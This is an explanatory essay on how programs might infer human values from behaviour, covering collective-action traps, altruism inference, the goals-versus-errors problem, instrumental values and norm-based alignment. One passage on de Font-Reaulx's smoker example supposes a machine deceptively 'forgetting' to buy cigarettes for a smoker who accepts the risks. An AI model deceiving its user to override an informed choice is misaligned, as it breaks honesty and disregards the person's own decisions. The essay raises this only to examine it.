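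Suppose a fisherman is caught in a collective-action trap on a lake he shares with 19 others, and also owns a private pond. On the pond, he throws back ten young fish today to catch six grown ones next year, so he must value six grown fish next year more than ten young ones now. On the lake, he keeps the young fish, because if he alone threw ten back, the 20 boats would share the six grown fish and he could expect only 0.3 of a fish. If all 20 boats threw back ten each, he would get six grown fish for his ten young ones, the same exchange he makes on the pond. A program that compared his choices on the pond and the lake could infer that he would gain from a limit on everyone's catch, even though he never throws fish back on the lake.

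The inference would be wrong if the programmer had left out a feature that matters to the fisherman. For instance, he might hate being told what to catch, which never happens on his own pond.

An auction experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how much the right assumption can help. One program could learn almost any reward for a simulated bidder. Another assumed that the bidder had a fixed average value for the item and wanted to win it for less than it was worth to him, so it had to estimate only that average. The researchers compared what bidders earned when they acted on the learned rewards, first against the original three rivals and then against rivals who valued the item less.

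| Bidder | Average earnings, original rivals | Average earnings, new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the true rewards | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Acts on the restricted program's estimate | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Acts on the flexible program's estimate | 0.223 | 0.366 |

The restricted program did well because the researchers built the bidders to fit its assumption, but nobody has a comparable list of everything real people care about.

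### The same person in different company

Watching someone interact with different partners can help separate what she wants for herself from her concern for others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models a person's reward as her own benefit plus a weighted share of other people's. When only one other person is present, this weight equals her altruistic weight.

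Suppose a program estimates that chopping onions is worth 1.0 to a cook when her partner gains 2 from it, and 1.4 when a different partner gains 4. The extra gain of 2 raises the value to her by 0.4, so her altruistic weight is 0.2. With the first partner, 0.4 of the 1.0 comes from her concern for the partner and 0.6 from her own liking for the work. If the program had data on her only with the first partner, it couldn't have distinguished her from someone who enjoyed chopping more and cared about nobody else.

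The program must also learn how much the partners gain, so it has to watch them in different groups too. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if everyone appears in two groups that differ enough, a program can identify each person's altruism exactly, and her own rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that people know what the others want, care equally about everyone they meet, and choose according to a version of the Boltzmann formula. In the model, people affect each other by changing the state of the world, so it suits a shared pasture, where an extra cow today leaves less grass tomorrow, better than a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

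Villin and Dimitrakakis tested several methods on simulated players in randomly generated three-player games, scaling the errors so that random guessing would score 1. Their best method had an error of 0.024 in estimating altruism with data from four groups, and 0.352 with data from one. An adapted version of Yu and colleagues' method had an error of 3.3, much worse than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair because that method received data from only one group, but another of Villin and Dimitrakakis's methods had an error of 0.059 with data from one group.

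In a second test, three simulated cooks, all selfish or slightly spiteful, worked in pairs. The researchers replaced one cook with a program whose altruism they could adjust. When the program had learned from all three pairs, it helped its partner almost as well as a program that knew what the cooks actually wanted. A rival method learned from only one pair, and turning up its altruism didn't make the partner better off. Sometimes the partner ended up worse off, because the program tried to help but supplied the wrong things. Human cooks would be a harder test, since nobody knows what rule they follow.

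An algorithm can also improve a game without learning what any one player wants. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, designed a program that changes the rules, records how people respond, and tests whether any utility functions could make their play socially optimal. The test extends Afriat's theorem about shoppers. If the play fails, the program measures how far the play was from passing and changes the rules again. This avoids optimising a mistaken reward. But play that passes would be best for some possible group of people, who may not want what the actual players want.

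### Goals and errors

Most of these methods assume that people usually choose what is better by their own standards. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't confirm this, because an observer can't separate a person's goals from her errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out that people systematically choose what they want least.

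The Boltzmann formula multiplies value by *β*, so very different people can produce the same record. Here are three explanations of Row's 73 defections.

| Explanation | Value of defecting minus value of cooperating | *β* | Predicted share of defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers defecting and usually manages it | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| She slightly prefers defecting and is very reliable | 0.1 | 10 | 73% |
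| She prefers cooperating and usually does the opposite | −1 | −1 | 73% |

The third explanation is absurd in this case, but less extreme versions of the problem are common. Row's 27 acts of cooperation could come from kindness or carelessness. A student who opens TikTok every day may enjoy it or be unable to resist it.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed having programs learn people's biases along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that if any kind of error is possible, a program can't tell whether it has learned them correctly. They suggest treating many mistakes as sensible shortcuts by people with limited time and attention, an approach called resource rationality. A shopper in a hurry might grab the wrong tin, but hurry probably wouldn't make her pick her least favourite every week. Assuming resource rationality makes some explanations of behaviour much less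 plausible, but people's choices can't prove the assumption. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* also needs such an assumption, because it estimates how rational players are using a model in which better moves are more likely.

The experimenters who tried to separate kindness from confusion in public-goods games faced the same problem. Asking people what they want doesn't completely remove it, because answering is also behaviour, and someone could always say the opposite of what she means, though hardly anyone thinks people do this. Researchers can still learn values under Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but only if they assume something about how people go wrong.

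### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, mentions not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run from one, yet anyone who knows he wants to stay healthy could guess this.

De Font-Reaulx argues that programs could make such guesses too, because people want many things as means to others. In his main example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A program that used inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and it could not infer that she wants to avoid the flu. He instead calculates the value of a result by adding what it is worth for its own sake to the value of the changes it makes in the chances of other results. If the vaccine lowers Miriam's risk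 of flu from 10 to 4 per cent, and having the flu would be as bad as losing 50 units, being vaccinated is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 units to her.

The same calculation can reveal a trap. Suppose a student values being invited to a party at 10, and using an app takes up time worth 2. While everyone else is on the app, having it raises her chance of an invitation from 40 to 90 per cent, which is worth 5, so she uses it. If nobody had the app, people would text each other, and her chance would be 90 per cent without it. A program that correctly modelled her reasons for using the app could infer that she would be 2 better off if everyone on campus stopped using it.

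The method has to infer a person's beliefs correctly as well as their values. De Font-Reaulx himself raises the hardest version of this problem, asking whether a machine should help someone smoke if he wrongly believes that smoking hardly affects his health and would stop if he knew better. If the machine serves the wants he would have with accurate beliefs, someone has to decide which of his beliefs are inaccurate. The machine might then pretend to forget to buy cigarettes for a smoker who has thought about the risks and accepts them. Telling smokers the facts and letting them decide would be less paternalistic, but it wouldn't help with those who don't believe the facts.

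### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change with the context, and that people can't always compare their values on a single scale. In their view, an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, and the people it affects should agree on those norms. An assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

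This could make a large difference in a trap. Suppose every fisherman on the lake has an AI assistant that plans his catch. If each assistant plans the best catch for its owner given what the other boats do, the fishermen will all overfish, perhaps more efficiently than before. If the norm for such assistants includes a catch limit, the fishermen can escape the trap without any program measuring how much they care about each other. Somebody still has to find out whether the fishermen would welcome a limit, and a binding vote would be better evidence of that than their catches.

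The main difficulty is deciding whose agreement counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to take part, and favour agreement over adding up preferences because it treats people as individuals with different aims. But people can disagree about who has a stake. Two petrol stations in a price war are also in a trap, and a norm against undercutting would free them from it at their customers' expense. A catch limit might raise the price of fish in the nearby town, and it would affect people who haven't been born yet and can't negotiate.

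### Values as reasons for choosing

Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, starts from what people pay attention to when they choose. A driver watches the road because he doesn't want to crash. Someone else tries to be honest with her friends because she thinks honesty is part of a good friendship. Edelman counts only the second kind of attention as a value. One of his tests is whether the person would be glad to have a clone take over the task. The driver probably would, but the woman would want to be honest with her friends herself.

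Edelman proposes that recommendation systems and measures of welfare count only "meaningful choices", those that express a value in this sense. If the student would happily let a machine check the app for invitations, her daily use wouldn't count in the app's favour. He would also like to ask people whose choices weren't meaningful whether they wish their situation had been different. This question suits a trap well because it is about the options a person had rather than the one she chose.

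In Edelman's own example, Janet takes a miserable job because her children need to eat. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family, Edelman counts her choice as an expression of her values, but if she was desperately looking for any job that would feed them, he thinks it reflects her situation more than her values. Janet might reply that feeding her children is what she cares about most. Edelman wants to avoid imposing "better values" on people, and his interviews let them describe their own, but the interviewer would still decide that some of Janet's choices count for less as evidence of what she values.

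Edelman's definition also leaves out what he calls social visions, such as ideas about how a nation or a family should be. This is a serious gap for studying traps, because a woman's wish for clean air in her city may be her main reason for wanting a rule that binds everyone, yet it might not count as a value. Edelman concedes that his method demands more introspection and eloquence than recording choices does, and that its results are much harder to verify.

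In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) pay more attention to shared aims. They call for "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons and separate their values from addictions, fads and social pressure. They point out that when a person puts her career before her relationships, a list of her preferences doesn't show whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. They also want to represent goods that people can have only together, such as trust within a community.

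They suggest that coordination failures and underspending on public goods occur partly because current models don't represent collective values clearly. This may be true of governments and companies that rely on such models. But two players in a prisoner's dilemma can know exactly what they both value and still defect. A better description of their shared aims would help only if someone used it to change the rules or the payoffs.

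Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. The model would limit what can count as a value but leave people free to choose among values. Edelman and colleagues would begin with things that most people recognise as values, such as love and responsibility. A minority might then have to persuade the majority that what it cares about is more than a taste.

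The paper has a good reply to the charge that using a thick model is less neutral than using preferences. Economists who discount choices made under addiction, or who choose which comparisons to ask people about, already rely on judgments about what matters. A thick model would at least make those judgments explicit, so people could challenge them. The paper acknowledges that this work is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

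A program that learns values from comparisons shows roughly how much a designer has to decide in advance. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), simulated people compare two courses of events, judging how well each serves a particular value and which they prefer overall. The program then groups people who weigh the values similarly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose comparisons because a program that learns from behaviour may identify the best course of action but be unable to rank the others. Researchers could also ask real people to compare courses of events that no individual could bring about, such as a year in which every boat on the lake limited its catch.

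But they fix the list of values beforehand and assume that people nearly agree on what each one means. If the list for the lake contained only "prosperity" and "fairness", a fisherman who wanted the herons to come back would have to express this as one or the other. The researchers could let him add a value, but if he and his neighbour both wrote "a healthy lake", someone would have to find out whether one meant herons and the other trout.
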